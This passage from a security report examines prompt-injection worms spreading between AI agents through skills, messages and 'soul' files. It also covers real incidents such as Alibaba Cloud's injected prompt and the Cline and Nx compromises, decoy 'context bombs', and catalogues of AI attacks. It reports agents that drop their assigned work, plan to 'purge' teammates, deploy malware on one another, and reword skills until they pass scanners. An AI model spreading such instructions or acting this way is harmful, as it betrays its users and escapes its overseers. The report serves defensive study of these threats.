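Attacks through skills succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web links. Skills also travelled further, averaging 4.8 steps in chains of up to five agents beyond the first, compared with 3.0 for direct messages. A skill stays the same file at every step, but models rewrite direct messages as they pass them on, which gradually turned an order from a "coordinator" into a suggestion from a peer. R therefore falls along a chain of direct messages, and a calculation that holds R constant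 overstates how far they would spread.

The attack also works on Hermes Agent, a separate program from OpenClaw. Its scanner blocked the original skills every time. After the researchers reworded the skills, all of them passed the scanner, and the worm succeeded in 57% of trials with MiniMax-M2.5. The same route succeeded in 91% of trials on OpenClaw.

In May, Zha and Wang reported attacks that spread between agents in three open-source programs, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. One message started a chain of three infected agents in each program, and another chain crossed from one program to another through a shared chat channel. Nobody had to click anything, because each program runs its agent on a schedule to check for work, and this check loaded the poisoned file. Zha and Wang say that with a short interval between checks, every agent in reach could be infected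 within minutes.

Zha and Wang also used language models to find wordings that survive summarising and paraphrasing, which had slowed AgentWorm's direct messages. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 100% of the time, at the first step and at later ones. That figure is weak evidence about current agents, because both models are old and Zha and Wang don't report the number of trials. They give better evidence for how the attack works than for how often it succeeds.

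### Ideas that spread by persuasion

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Anthropic researchers, examines how ideas and goals spread between AI agents. A "mind virus" is an idea or goal that leads any agent that adopts it to pass it on. The researchers had a language model, Kimi K2.5, write candidate mind viruses and revise them over many generations according to how well they spread.

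In the first setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them was infected from the start. A belief in the supremacy of AI over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some infected Gemini agents planned to "purge" teammates who hadn't joined, though seriously harmful actions were rare. Harmless ideas spread more easily. For example, a team of Haiku agents adopted whale welfare as a cause, left its assigned work and started writing code to translate whale calls. Spread dropped sharply when the first agent could reach only one teammate, because that teammate seldom infected the others.

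In the second setting, agents met briefly in a chain of two-agent meetings, and each agent's context was wiped afterwards, so the idea could persist only if it was saved to a file. The researchers also used this setting to test four instructions to take specific actions, ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advert to deleting files or running a stranger's installation script. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

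Infected agents spread the text far more often when they stored it in their "soul" file, which the software loads into the context at the start of every session. About 88% of them did so, and 55% of their meetings produced a new infection. The other 12% stored it elsewhere, and only 17% of their meetings produced one, mostly because the infected agent never brought the subject up. The weighted average is about 50%, so an infected agent would have to meet more than two clean ones for the outbreak to grow.

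Zha and Wang found that agents complied more with text loaded as part of a user's message than with text loaded among the standing instructions, where the soul file goes. This need not contradict *Mind Viruses*, because they compared two kinds of file that the software loads into the context, while many of the weaker files in *Mind Viruses* were ones the agent had to open itself. Both results suggest that a threat model should list every file that an agent can write to and that the software later loads automatically.

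Ideas changed as they spread. One virus began as a claim that AI agents depend on American technology and should favour American dominance. Several meetings later, agents were passing on a note that they depended on the Linux computers running them. The infection rate hadn't fallen, but the message no longer served the attacker's goal. The versions that kept their content generally included an instruction for each agent to copy the text word for word.

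Susceptibility was only loosely related to general ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the specific instructions and warned the other agent about them, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Agents with work to do spread the text less, often because they moved on to the work and didn't return to the text.

The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed to evolve a virus that could spread through its posts. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the virus's text. A hybrid that used an installation script to overwrite the agent's soul file did moderately well on Gemini 3 Flash. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread a virus this way but no sign that any had succeeded on a large scale.

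### Is a short warning enough?

*Mind Viruses* reports that adding a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to an agent's soul file made the agent almost totally immune to them. The protection held even when the researchers evolved new viruses to overcome it, and some agents given the paragraph persuaded infected ones to clean their own files. If this were true of all agents, a few lines of text would be enough for containment.

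*AgentWorm* is strong evidence that it isn't. Zhang and colleagues tried three sets of written rules from the OpenClaw community, each adding to the one before. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on four models.

| Route | No added rules | General caution | Plus "outside text is data" | Plus a ban on outside changes to configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
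| Shared skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

The rise from 65% to 75% for skills could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 60 trials. The overall pattern is clearer. Even the strictest rules, which named the files the worm changes, let 37% of attacks succeed. With five contacts per infected system, R is 1.85, so the outbreak still grows.

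Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Papadopoulos and colleagues warned agents specifically about self-spreading ideas, and their viruses arrived as a conversation that the agent could recognise from the warning. AgentWorm's text looks like routine setup steps and arrives in a skill, through a process meant to change how the agent works. The studies also used mostly different models. Once the worm's text was in the configuration file, the model read it alongside the rules, gave both the same authority and tended to follow whichever was more specific.

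The test against evolved viruses also provides only limited reassurance. Papadopoulos and colleagues say they didn't optimise their search and that existing jailbreak methods might do better, and most of the 12 published defences in the previous section looked strong until somebody attacked them with more effort. A warning is easy to add and worth including, particularly for agents that mainly talk to other agents, but a team shouldn't count on it for agents that install skills or edit their own configuration.

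### Worms that break into machines

People also use "AI worm" for something different. In June 2026, researchers presented a computer worm that uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine it encounters. According to the researchers' website, CleverHans, it moves between servers, workstations and smart devices. Machines too weak to run the model send queries to infected machines with graphics processors.

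In a related Anthropic report from October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied whether a small model could copy itself onto cheap household devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. A population of copies might take days to double, but there would be no central place to switch it off.

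These worms copy a program or a model, whereas a self-replicating injection copies text. They can infect a television box with no AI on it, but an injection can't, because nothing on the box reads the text as an instruction. The worms therefore don't meet this report's test for malicious data, and the defences are the usual ones of patching software and separating networks. A threat model should list them separately and link their entry to the one for injections, since an injection could cause an agent to download and run a worm.

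### Spread without an attacker

Ideas and habits could also spread among agents without anyone intending it. Papadopoulos and colleagues designed their viruses, but they note that others might emerge without design. Simple imitation could be enough. For example, an agent might see that a teammate's shortcut passed an automatic check and then use it in its own work.

Nobody would have made that shortcut to influence other agents, so it isn't malicious data. It also contains no order to pass anything on. A filter for hidden instructions would find none, and an agent reading a colleague's finished work might not think a warning about self-spreading ideas was relevant. An attacker could also try planting one successful shortcut in a shared project and leaving the agents to imitate it.

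Conflict between agents can produce something closer to an attack. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model, with competing goals for rewriting a shared program, deployed self-replicating malware against one another. This was ordinary malware, but no outsider was involved, so a threat model that starts from outside attackers would miss it, as it would miss a copied shortcut.

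Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody built for them. People have found messages from AI agents on a public wiki, where any agent that browses the web could read them. Traits can also pass between models through training data, as described earlier, but that requires a new round of training, whereas a message can reach another agent within seconds.

### Containing an outbreak

Each term in the formula for R suggests a control. A company can reduce contacts by limiting how many recipients an agent may write to without a person's approval. If infected agents could message only four others instead of 20, the first example's R would fall from 2 to 0.4 without any improvement in the model. The limit would hinder an agent that sends newsletters, but most agents probably don't need to write to 20 people at once.

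Software can reduce the share of agents that read the text by restricting what passes between them. Cross recommends checking one agent's output against a fixed structure before it enters another agent's context. For example, a field that holds only a date can't contain an instruction. Agents that share free text, such as code comments or customer emails, can't use this check everywhere.

The last term, adoption, depends partly on the model. OpenAI now trains its models against attacks whose goals include self-reproduction. Permissions matter as well, but restricting commands can stop a worm's damage without stopping its spread. When Zhang and colleagues restricted which commands an agent could run, the worm's commands stopped working and the overall success rate fell to zero. The text still reached the configuration file in 75% of trials, and agents still passed it on in 70%. With five contacts,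 R would be 3.5. The agents were spreading the worm without running its commands, which is arguably worse for a defender who watches only for damage.

Running all of an agent's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose changes disappear after the session, reduced the worm's saving, execution and spread to zero because it had nowhere lasting to write. OpenClaw already included this option, but none of the 82 usable configuration files that the researchers found on the code-sharing site GitHub enabled it. People who publish their configurations may not be typical, though 14 of the files came from active deployments. A sandbox also discards changes the owner wanted to keep, so an agent that needs lasting memory has to store it elsewhere, and that store becomes another input channel. A sandbox wouldn't stop an injection that spreads within one session without needing storage, such as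 the quoted email.

Zha and Wang propose a more selective rule. Software labels any file that untrusted text has influenced, and refuses to load it into the context while the agent can still take risky actions. If the agent reads untrusted text directly, it temporarily can't take those actions. They prove that this breaks the cycle if the software catches every read and never loses a label. It blocked all their attacks on one of the three programs. They say ordinary work continued but give no measurements. The risky actions include sending messages to other agents or outside systems, so an assistant that had just read a stranger's email couldn't answer it without some exception, which an attacker would try to exploit.

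An injection that agents copy word for word stays effective, but software can easily spot the same paragraph in the outgoing messages of 30 agents. An injection that each agent rewrites is harder to match and tends to weaken, though Zha and Wang designed their wordings to lose less of their effect.

Cleaning up one agent at a time may not end an outbreak, because agents that are still infected can reinfect the cleaned ones. Zhang and colleagues project that between 37% and 58% of the population would stay infected, depending on the model, even if operators cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle. They use the same guess of five contacts and assume that a cleaned agent is as easy to infect as before. A company would do better to cut the agents' connections first, then clean every file they load automatically and block the known attack text before reconnecting them. It can do this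 quickly only if it already has a list of which agents can write to which others.

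## Who already uses these attacks, and what harm have they done?

Most of the attacks described so far are experiments by people who meant no harm. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue separates these from real attacks by labelling each technique's maturity. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work in a study, "demonstrated" if a red team or similar exercise has shown it working on a realistic AI-enabled system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. EchoLeak, for example, was a demonstration.

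The label applies to the technique, so a single incident can make a technique "realized" even if criminals rarely use it. The label also doesn't mean the attack worked. Showing harm takes further evidence, such as a stolen password or a missing payment. That evidence exists for some older kinds of attack, including the kind used in the wig fraud against ID.me. For attacks on language models and agents, there are many known attempts but only a few cases of confirmed harm.

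### Text written to fool AI defences

Some malware now contains text meant for the AI tools that inspect it. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) mentions a 2025 case in which the security company Check Point found malware containing text that described it as harmless. Check Point tested the text on two OpenAI models, and it fooled neither.

Another company, Socket, found malicious software packages containing strings designed to trigger a model's safety refusals. A model that refuses to continue never finishes its analysis, so the attacker doesn't need to convince it of anything. The attack works if the surrounding software treats a refusal as "no threat found" and lets the package through. If the software sends the package to a human analyst instead, the attacker has only drawn attention to it.

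In March 2026, Cloudflare found similar text in scripts on Workers, its service for running customers' code. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes the scripts as attempts to manipulate the company's detection systems. Cloudflare then added varying amounts of such text to scripts by hand to measure how the text affected several language models' verdicts.

### Hidden instructions on websites, and tools for sale

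Attackers also target AI agents that browse the web. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, reports indirect prompt injections on live websites. Four months later, the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026). The hidden text shows that attackers tried to get money, but only a record of a payment would show that they succeeded.

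Criminals who can't write injections themselves may soon be able to rent them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that people on closed criminal forums are developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, including ones that use calendar invitations or malicious adverts. Some services start at about $150 a month, according to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. A seller's advert is weak evidence that a tool works, because sellers have reason to exaggerate, but it is better evidence of demand. A low price would matter even if the tools were mediocre, because a buyer can send the same invitation to thousands of people.

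### Attacks through software projects

The clearest cases of harm come from software development, where agents often have permission to run commands and many of the files they read come from strangers.

In July 2025 an attacker got a malicious change into Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant, and Amazon distributed it to a very large number of machines. The change contained an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer's systems had changed.

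A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Their code searched each machine for passwords and keys. If it found a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, it also ran the agent with a written instruction to look for valuable files. The malware then posted what it found to GitHub under the victims' own accounts, leaking more than 2,000 secrets. It's hard to say how much of the theft was due to malicious data, because the attackers were already running ordinary code on the machines, and that code could have done the whole search.

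Prompt injection seems to have mattered more in a case from February 2026. Someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent, that installed OpenClaw on the computer of anyone who downloaded it. It had about 4,000 downloads before Cline withdrew it some eight hours later. A security researcher had already shown that an instruction in the title of a bug report could take over the AI assistant that sorted Cline's bug reports, and that an attacker could then obtain the credentials for publishing new versions. The attacker apparently used that route. The harm was fairly mild because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute malware.

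Later that month, an account calling itself an autonomous research agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, attacked several public projects on GitHub. In one, it replaced the standing instructions for the project's AI code reviewer with its own. The reviewer, also a Claude model, detected the injection and refused to follow it. The account had more success with conventional exploits, which it used to steal an access token from another project. Outsiders can't be sure how much a person was directing the account.

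In both the Nx and GitHub attacks, conventional methods caused much of the damage, which supports the view that an attacker who has a reliable ordinary exploit will use it. The Cline case is different because the credential theft, itself conventional, apparently depended on an AI assistant that could run commands and that read bug reports from strangers, which a person would have done ten years ago.

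### Why nobody knows how common this is

Most published sightings of these attacks come from companies that sell security products. Cloudflare sees code on its own platform, Proofpoint sells email security and watches criminal forums, and Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks sell products that inspect companies' internet traffic. These companies gain from making the problem look large, but their reports may still be right, and each company can see things that academics can't. Each also sees a different part of the problem.

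A count of malicious pages is also a poor measure of risk unless it comes with the number of pages searched and the number of agents that visit them. Suppose a scan finds one page in a million with a malicious instruction, agents read 100 million pages a day, and 0.2% of exposures succeed (about the rate for a single Gray Swan attempt against Claude Opus 5):

100,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.002 = 0.2 successes a day

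That is one success every five days across all those agents. But attackers choose where to put their pages. If they put them where agents go 100 times as often, the same number of pages would cause 20 successes a day. So the rate measured across the whole web could be tiny even if an agent that reads bug reports or product reviews faces a serious risk.

Detection problems also skew the counts, in an unknown direction. Scanners find crude injections more easily than ones written as ordinary advice, and a victim may never learn that an agent leaked something. But some hidden instructions on the web are jokes, tests by researchers or attempts to get a better product review, and a scanner may count them as attacks too.

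Attackers are clearly trying these methods, and at least a few attempts have caused harm, mostly to software developers. The evidence is not yet good enough to estimate how many attempts there have been or how much money they have cost.

### Context bombs

Defenders have started to use the same weakness against attackers. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network has to read what it finds there, so the company can leave text for it. Companies already plant canaries, decoys such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. Tracebit, which sells canaries, has added text that is meant to stop or mislead an intruding agent, and calls it a context bomb.

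Tracebit's first version, published in July 2026, borrowed the trick from the malicious packages that Socket found. Tracebit hid a short string in a fake secret that referred to a subject the model's developer or provider blocks. Dangerous biology worked best on leading Western models, and topics politically sensitive in China worked best on Chinese models from Chinese providers. To test this, Tracebit built an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths, gave each agent a low-privilege login and told it to do as much as it could without destroying anything. Over 152 runs with five models, the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 93% to 0%.

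The comparison was flawed because the baseline account had no canaries, while the other had a canary containing a bomb, so the two differed in more than the text. Tracebit's follow-up in October, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), put ordinary canaries in the baseline as well. It tested nine new techniques, separately and all together, on seven models, with 773 runs of up to two hours each, or about ten per model in each condition. This time Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal or a block by the provider, so the results reflect deception rather than safety filters.

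One technique was a fake security report that labelled the real targets canaries. Some agents treated the report as true and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. Another technique gave agents encrypted material to crack in stages. The table shows how many runs reached at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges.

| What Tracebit added | Models | Without it | With it |
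|---|---|---|---|
| Fake security report | Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber | 39 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Staged encryption | GLM | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| All nine techniques | Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Cyber | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| All nine techniques | Astra, GLM and Claude Opus | 31 of 31 | 13 of 30 |

The encryption did not stop any attacker, but it raised GLM's average time to a first objective from 4 minutes to 31. That could give a security team enough time to respond to the canary's alarm. With all nine techniques, no run reached an objective within five minutes, compared with 41 of 71 baseline runs.

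Tracebit reports that the average number of objectives per run fell by 91%, from 2.48 to 0.23, but the results varied widely between models. OpenAI's Astra still reached at least one objective in eight of its ten runs and averaged 1.1 per run, so it accounted for about 11 of the roughly 16 objectives that all seven models completed. Tracebit also says it has found more capable models harder to deceive. A company that expects attackers to use the best available model should probably look at Astra's result first, although with only ten runs that result is quite uncertain.

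The cost figures also need careful interpretation. For the six models with complete records, the attacker's spending on the model rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10 for each objective reached, but $31 is little to a criminal who hopes to steal thousands of dollars. Tracebit accepts that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel. Claude Opus reached an objective in three of ten runs, so five independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of at least one success. In practice, the first attempt would probably set off an alarm, which is a good reason to have someone ready to respond when a trap is triggered.

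Tracebit designed the experiment carefully. The control runs use the same model, provider, prompt and time limit, and each run starts in a fresh account. Tracebit says it learned from earlier trials, in which agents noticed that the AWS environment was fake or found access left behind by previous agents. Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, which also sell security services, have reached a similar conclusion about decoys. Chee (2026), in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*, cites their research, in which AI models often fell for decoys.

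### How attackers could adapt

The July version depends on the model having safety rules to trigger. Schneier on Security's *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* points out that it won't work on models without guardrails, and predicts that more attackers will run such models themselves. In September, Tracebit tested this on Qwen3.8-27B and on "abliterated" versions of it, which are modified to remove the tendency to refuse. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports that a new kind of text stopped both the original and the abliterated versions without relying on a refusal. The abliterated versions were also worse attackers, gaining administrator access in 2.3% of runs compared with 20.5% for the original. These results answer the objection for one fairly small model, but they don't show that removing refusals would weaken a much larger one.

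Attackers can also check whether something is a decoy before they touch it. Gans (2026), in *Calibrated Bait*, works out what this does to the defender's best strategy. Suppose a real key is worth $1,000 to an intruder and using a fake one costs them $1,000, because they get caught. An intruder who can't tell the keys apart will use one as long as no more than half are fake. The defender wants to catch as many intruders as possible, so the best share of fakes seems to be just under half. But at that share a perfect test would save the intruder $500 per key on average, which is the most it could ever be worth:

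value of the test = share of fakes × $1,000 (when at most half are fake)

If the test costs $200, the defender has to cut the share of fakes to 20% to make testing unprofitable. The intruder gains from having the test available even if they never use it. An AI agent that can inspect a key's technical details in seconds makes the test even cheaper.

Gans also shows that in some conditions, making it easier for intruders to test for decoys reduces the number of decoys they touch without reducing attacks on real resources. A month with few canary alerts might then mean that attackers have become better at spotting the canaries.

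### Alibaba Cloud's message to visiting agents

Context bombs are left in a system for intruders, but in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud admitted to sending instructions to a customer's agent. A developer had been using an AI agent with the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when ordinary queries began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some of them returned about 7,000 bytes of English text addressed to the agent. The text included a request for the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the address of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools.

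*Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the text also pressured the agent by threatening to reject the request and offering a code that would supposedly unlock further requests. The developer sent nothing. There is no evidence that anyone else's agent sent data, but Alibaba hasn't said whether it received any.

The developer's checks suggest that the text came from Alibaba's own service, not a tampered copy of the tool. The connection had a valid certificate for the company's domain, and the text appeared only when a request carried the tool's exact identifying string. The developer ran these checks on one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, but Alibaba then confirmed the practice. It said that very frequent calls through an AI agent had triggered an anti-abuse measure, that it would use the details only for security, and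 that it would stop delivering such measures as prompts.

That explanation is incomplete, since a single request with the right identifying string was enough to bring back the text. James Kettle, a researcher at the security company PortSwigger, had published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began. It had come from a website he was testing with an AI tool, under a private programme that pays people to find flaws. Nobody has confirmed that the two events are connected.

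Some of the usual defences may not stop an attack like this one. The text told the agent to send its answer to an address on Alibaba's own domain, so a rule allowing the agent to contact only that domain wouldn't have stopped the leak. A valid certificate confirmed who had sent the text, but not whether the agent should obey it. Labelling tool results as untrusted may not be enough either. Cornelißen mentions that ARTEX, a security-testing program, did this, but its model still carried out an injected command.

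### When is it fair to mislead someone else's agent?

The case for context bombs is fairly strong when they stay inside the defender's own system, because an intruder has no right to accurate information about a network they have broken into. The traps are also cheap, since the defender writes the text once while the attacker pays for every minute the agent spends on it. Another argument is that AI agents can act too fast for people to review each action. In July 2026, an evaluation of AI agents led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, with about 17,600 automated actions over four and a half days.

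The main danger is to the defender. A fake report that calls real targets decoys could mislead the company's own agents, or a new employee, as easily as an intruder. Tracebit suggests placing bombs where legitimate agents seldom look and choosing subjects that affect only models the company doesn't use. That helps, but someone still has to keep a record of every false document and keep those documents out of any store that the company's assistants search.

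Hidden text is harder to justify when it reaches people who haven't broken in. In October 2026, researchers hid a message for a group of agents that had made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service, according to Amir (2026), *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*. The agents replied, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud*, reports that they thanked the researchers who were misleading them. The agents turned out to be part of a Tencent test, and one of their tasks was to find out which gate people use at a zoo. The message helped identify agents that were causing trouble, but the case also shows how easily a defender can mistake a badly supervised test for an attack.

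Alibaba's version was worse because it went to a paying customer and asked for private information unrelated to the queries. An ordinary error message or a rate limit would have dealt with heavy use. Whatever the company intended, the text meets the definition of malicious data, since it was there to make someone else's agent act against its user's interests. A threat model for an agent should therefore treat replies from well-known suppliers, including error messages, as untrusted input.

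## What do the existing catalogues of attacks cover, and what do they miss?

Several organisations publish catalogues of attacks on AI systems, so a team writing a threat model doesn't have to think of every attack itself. The catalogues include many of the same attacks but sort them differently. The same attack may have one entry in one catalogue, appear under three headings in another and be split into a series of steps in a third.

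We can compare the catalogues using one example. Suppose the email assistant can also search its owner's shared company documents. A supplier uploads a product manual containing a hidden instruction to forward recent invoices to an outside address. When the owner asks about the product, the assistant retrieves the manual and forwards the invoices.

### One poisoned manual in seven schemes

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Their index sorts attacks only by type of AI, either predictive (such as a spam filter) or generative, and then by goal. The manual is an indirect prompt injection, which the index lists under availability, integrity and privacy. Since the attacker wants the invoices, the privacy listing fits best, but another privacy entry, "compromising connected resources",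 might fit too.

Kiribuchi and colleagues object to these overlaps. They say that indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs" describe the same attack in terms of different goals, and that model poisoning has three reference numbers. The overlaps make incidents harder to count, but the headings are still useful for planning. The same hidden text could be used to leak the invoices or delete them, and a company would prepare differently for each.

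MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal at each step, which it calls a tactic. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. Fourteen have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, and the other two cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it. In ATLAS's terms, the supplier tests the hidden text (AI attack staging), gets it into the document store (initial access), has the assistant gather the invoices (collection) and receives them (exfiltration). This helps a defender, who can look for a way to stop each step.

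Some definitions inherited from ordinary intrusions fit less well. ATLAS defines "execution" as running malicious code, but the attack in the manual is only a sentence of English. Its definition of "persistence", keeping a foothold in a system, gives poisoned training data and altered models as typical examples, although a note in an agent's memory can also keep a foothold. MITRE has been adapting the scheme to agents. In October 2025 it added "lateral movement", meaning the spread from one part of a system to another, and noted in the definition that agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. ATLAS labels techniques by maturity and by the kind of system they apply to, such as predictive, generative or agentic AI.

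OWASP, an organisation best known for its list of common weaknesses in web applications, publishes ranked lists of ten items. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first, and its list for agents, published that December, puts "agent goal hijack" first. The manual fits both entries. A team can discuss ten items in one meeting, but the ranking reflects applications in general, so the top item may not be the biggest problem for a company whose agent reads only text written by its own staff. Kiribuchi and colleagues add that the language-model list gives little detail on what an attacker must be able to do, and that its focus on language models limits its use for other kinds of AI. OWASP has a separate list for machine learning, which would suit the team behind a tumour classifier better.

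The catalogue by Kiribuchi and colleagues, who work at Japan's AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks by technical method and keeps their results in a separate list. It has eleven attacks and eleven impacts, with links between them. The manual is simply a prompt injection whose impact is a leak of internal data. A team can also use the links in reverse, starting from a result it fears. For a model that gives wrong answers, for example, the table points to data poisoning, evasion and Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits in a computer's memory chips by accessing neighbouring cells over and over. (Rowhammer isn't malicious data, because it works without a model reading anything.)

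This is the easiest of the catalogues to use, but it is uneven. Prompt injection alone leads to six of the eleven impacts, so a team securing an agent will find most of its concerns under that one heading. The heading also includes jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get round a developer's rules. A threat model should list these separately from attacks on the user by a stranger, because the attacker and the input channel are different.

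Two other schemes are closer to methods than to catalogues. MAESTRO, published in 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model to the other agents around the system. The team then looks for threats within and between the layers. ASTRIDE adapts STRIDE by adding a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. The manual has no obvious place in STRIDE but fits in this category, though the category is so broad that most of an agent's distinctive threats end up in it.

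| Scheme | Sorts by | Where the manual goes |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Type of AI, then goal | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy |
| ATLAS | The attacker's steps | Several tactics, from attack staging to exfiltration |
| OWASP, language models | Rank | Prompt injection |
| OWASP, agents | Rank | Agent goal hijack |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Technical method, linked to impact | Prompt injection, leading to a leak of internal data |
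| MAESTRO | Layer of the system | Enters through the data layer and takes effect in the agent's software |
| ASTRIDE | STRIDE plus one category | Attacks specific to AI agents |

### Small changes that break the agreement

The schemes mostly agree about the manual, but they agree less if the attack changes slightly.

Suppose the manual contains no instruction, only a false statement that the supplier's bank details have changed. This can do just as much damage, and studies such as *PoisonedRAG* have tested documents of this kind. The statement isn't clearly a prompt injection, because it doesn't tell the assistant to do anything. It isn't data poisoning as Vassilev and colleagues define it either, because no model trains on it, and their index has no entry for document stores. The ATLAS technique "RAG poisoning" (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation) fits better, because its name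 refers to where the text goes, whatever it says. However, Kiribuchi and colleagues match that technique to prompt injection. A team that looks up "poisoning" may therefore find advice on protecting training data, which doesn't protect a shared folder.

Neither the NIST index nor the Japanese list has an entry for agent memory or for attacks between AI systems, so neither has a place for an attack in which an assistant saves a hidden instruction in its memory or passes it to a colleague's assistant. The NIST taxonomy covers the security of agents in less than a page. OWASP's list for agents has entries for both cases. Most of this difference is probably due to timing, since the NIST taxonomy came out in March 2025 and the Japanese list that June, before much of the research on memory attacks and agent worms. A team using either one to build a threat model for an agent should add a newer source.

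An update won't fix every gap. The definitions of all 16 ATLAS tactics begin with "The adversary is", so they don't naturally cover an agent that adds a line to its report to get it past a reviewing agent, or a synthetic dataset whose supplier doesn't know that its model is biased. OWASP's list for agents comes closer, with entries for rogue agents and for failures that cascade from one agent to another. A catalogue of attacks can reasonably leave out accidents, but a team then needs another way to find them.

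The catalogues also differ on what counts as an attack on AI. Kiribuchi and colleagues include malicious code hidden in a model file and fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training, neither of which they found in the NIST taxonomy. They found no match in ATLAS for five of their entries, including Rowhammer and "prompt stealing" (working out someone's prompt from its output). Their comparison dates from mid-2025, and ATLAS has changed since.

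### When an AI writes the data and another AI reads it

None of these schemes has a main heading for whether a human or an AI wrote the malicious data. A NIST draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), comes closer. It goes through the 106 outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework, such as keeping an inventory of software, and suggests what AI changes about each. Its advice falls into three areas: protecting an organisation's own AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for defence ("Defend"), and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart").

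An injection that one AI writes for another to read belongs to both Secure and Thwart. The draft introduces Thwart with three examples of AI-enabled attacks: realistic phishing messages and deepfakes that deceive staff, new kinds of malware that evade detection, and agents that carry out an intrusion on their own. None of these examples involves the attacker's AI producing data to mislead the victim's AI.

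The detailed tables come closer. The item on identifying threats has top priority in all three areas (Secure, Defend and Thwart). Its Defend column mentions AI-enabled threats that "directly target or mislead defensive systems" and gives agent manipulation as an example. Its Thwart column is about training staff to recognise phishing and other deception. The Defend column therefore applies to an AI-written injection aimed at a company's AI alarm system. It applies less well to the same injection aimed at the email assistant, which isn't a defensive system. The Secure column covers that injection as adversarial input but doesn't mention that an AI may have written it.

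This omission hardly matters for most defences, because the assistant reads the same words whoever wrote them, and a limit on its permissions works equally well. Sorting attacks by author would also be awkward, since defenders often can't tell who the author is. Megas and colleagues advise separately tracking network traffic from people, ordinary programs and AI tools inside the organisation, but accept that outside traffic is difficult to divide into human and automated.

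The omission matters more for testing. Megas and colleagues say that AI-enabled attacks differ from others in their speed, scale and ease of launch, and are "dynamic and optimized". The adaptive attacks on 12 published defences showed that all of this applies to injections. But a company could follow the advice under Thwart by training its staff, and the advice under Secure by testing its assistant on a fixed list of known injections, without ever testing it against an attacker that learns from failed attempts.

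The draft is stronger on data in general. Megas and colleagues treat everything an AI system takes in, during training or in use, as part of its supply chain, and say the origin of data deserves as much weight as that of software and hardware. They also describe a network monitor that keeps learning while in use. An attacker could repeatedly set off its alarm without doing harm, until the monitor learned to ignore the signs of a real attack.

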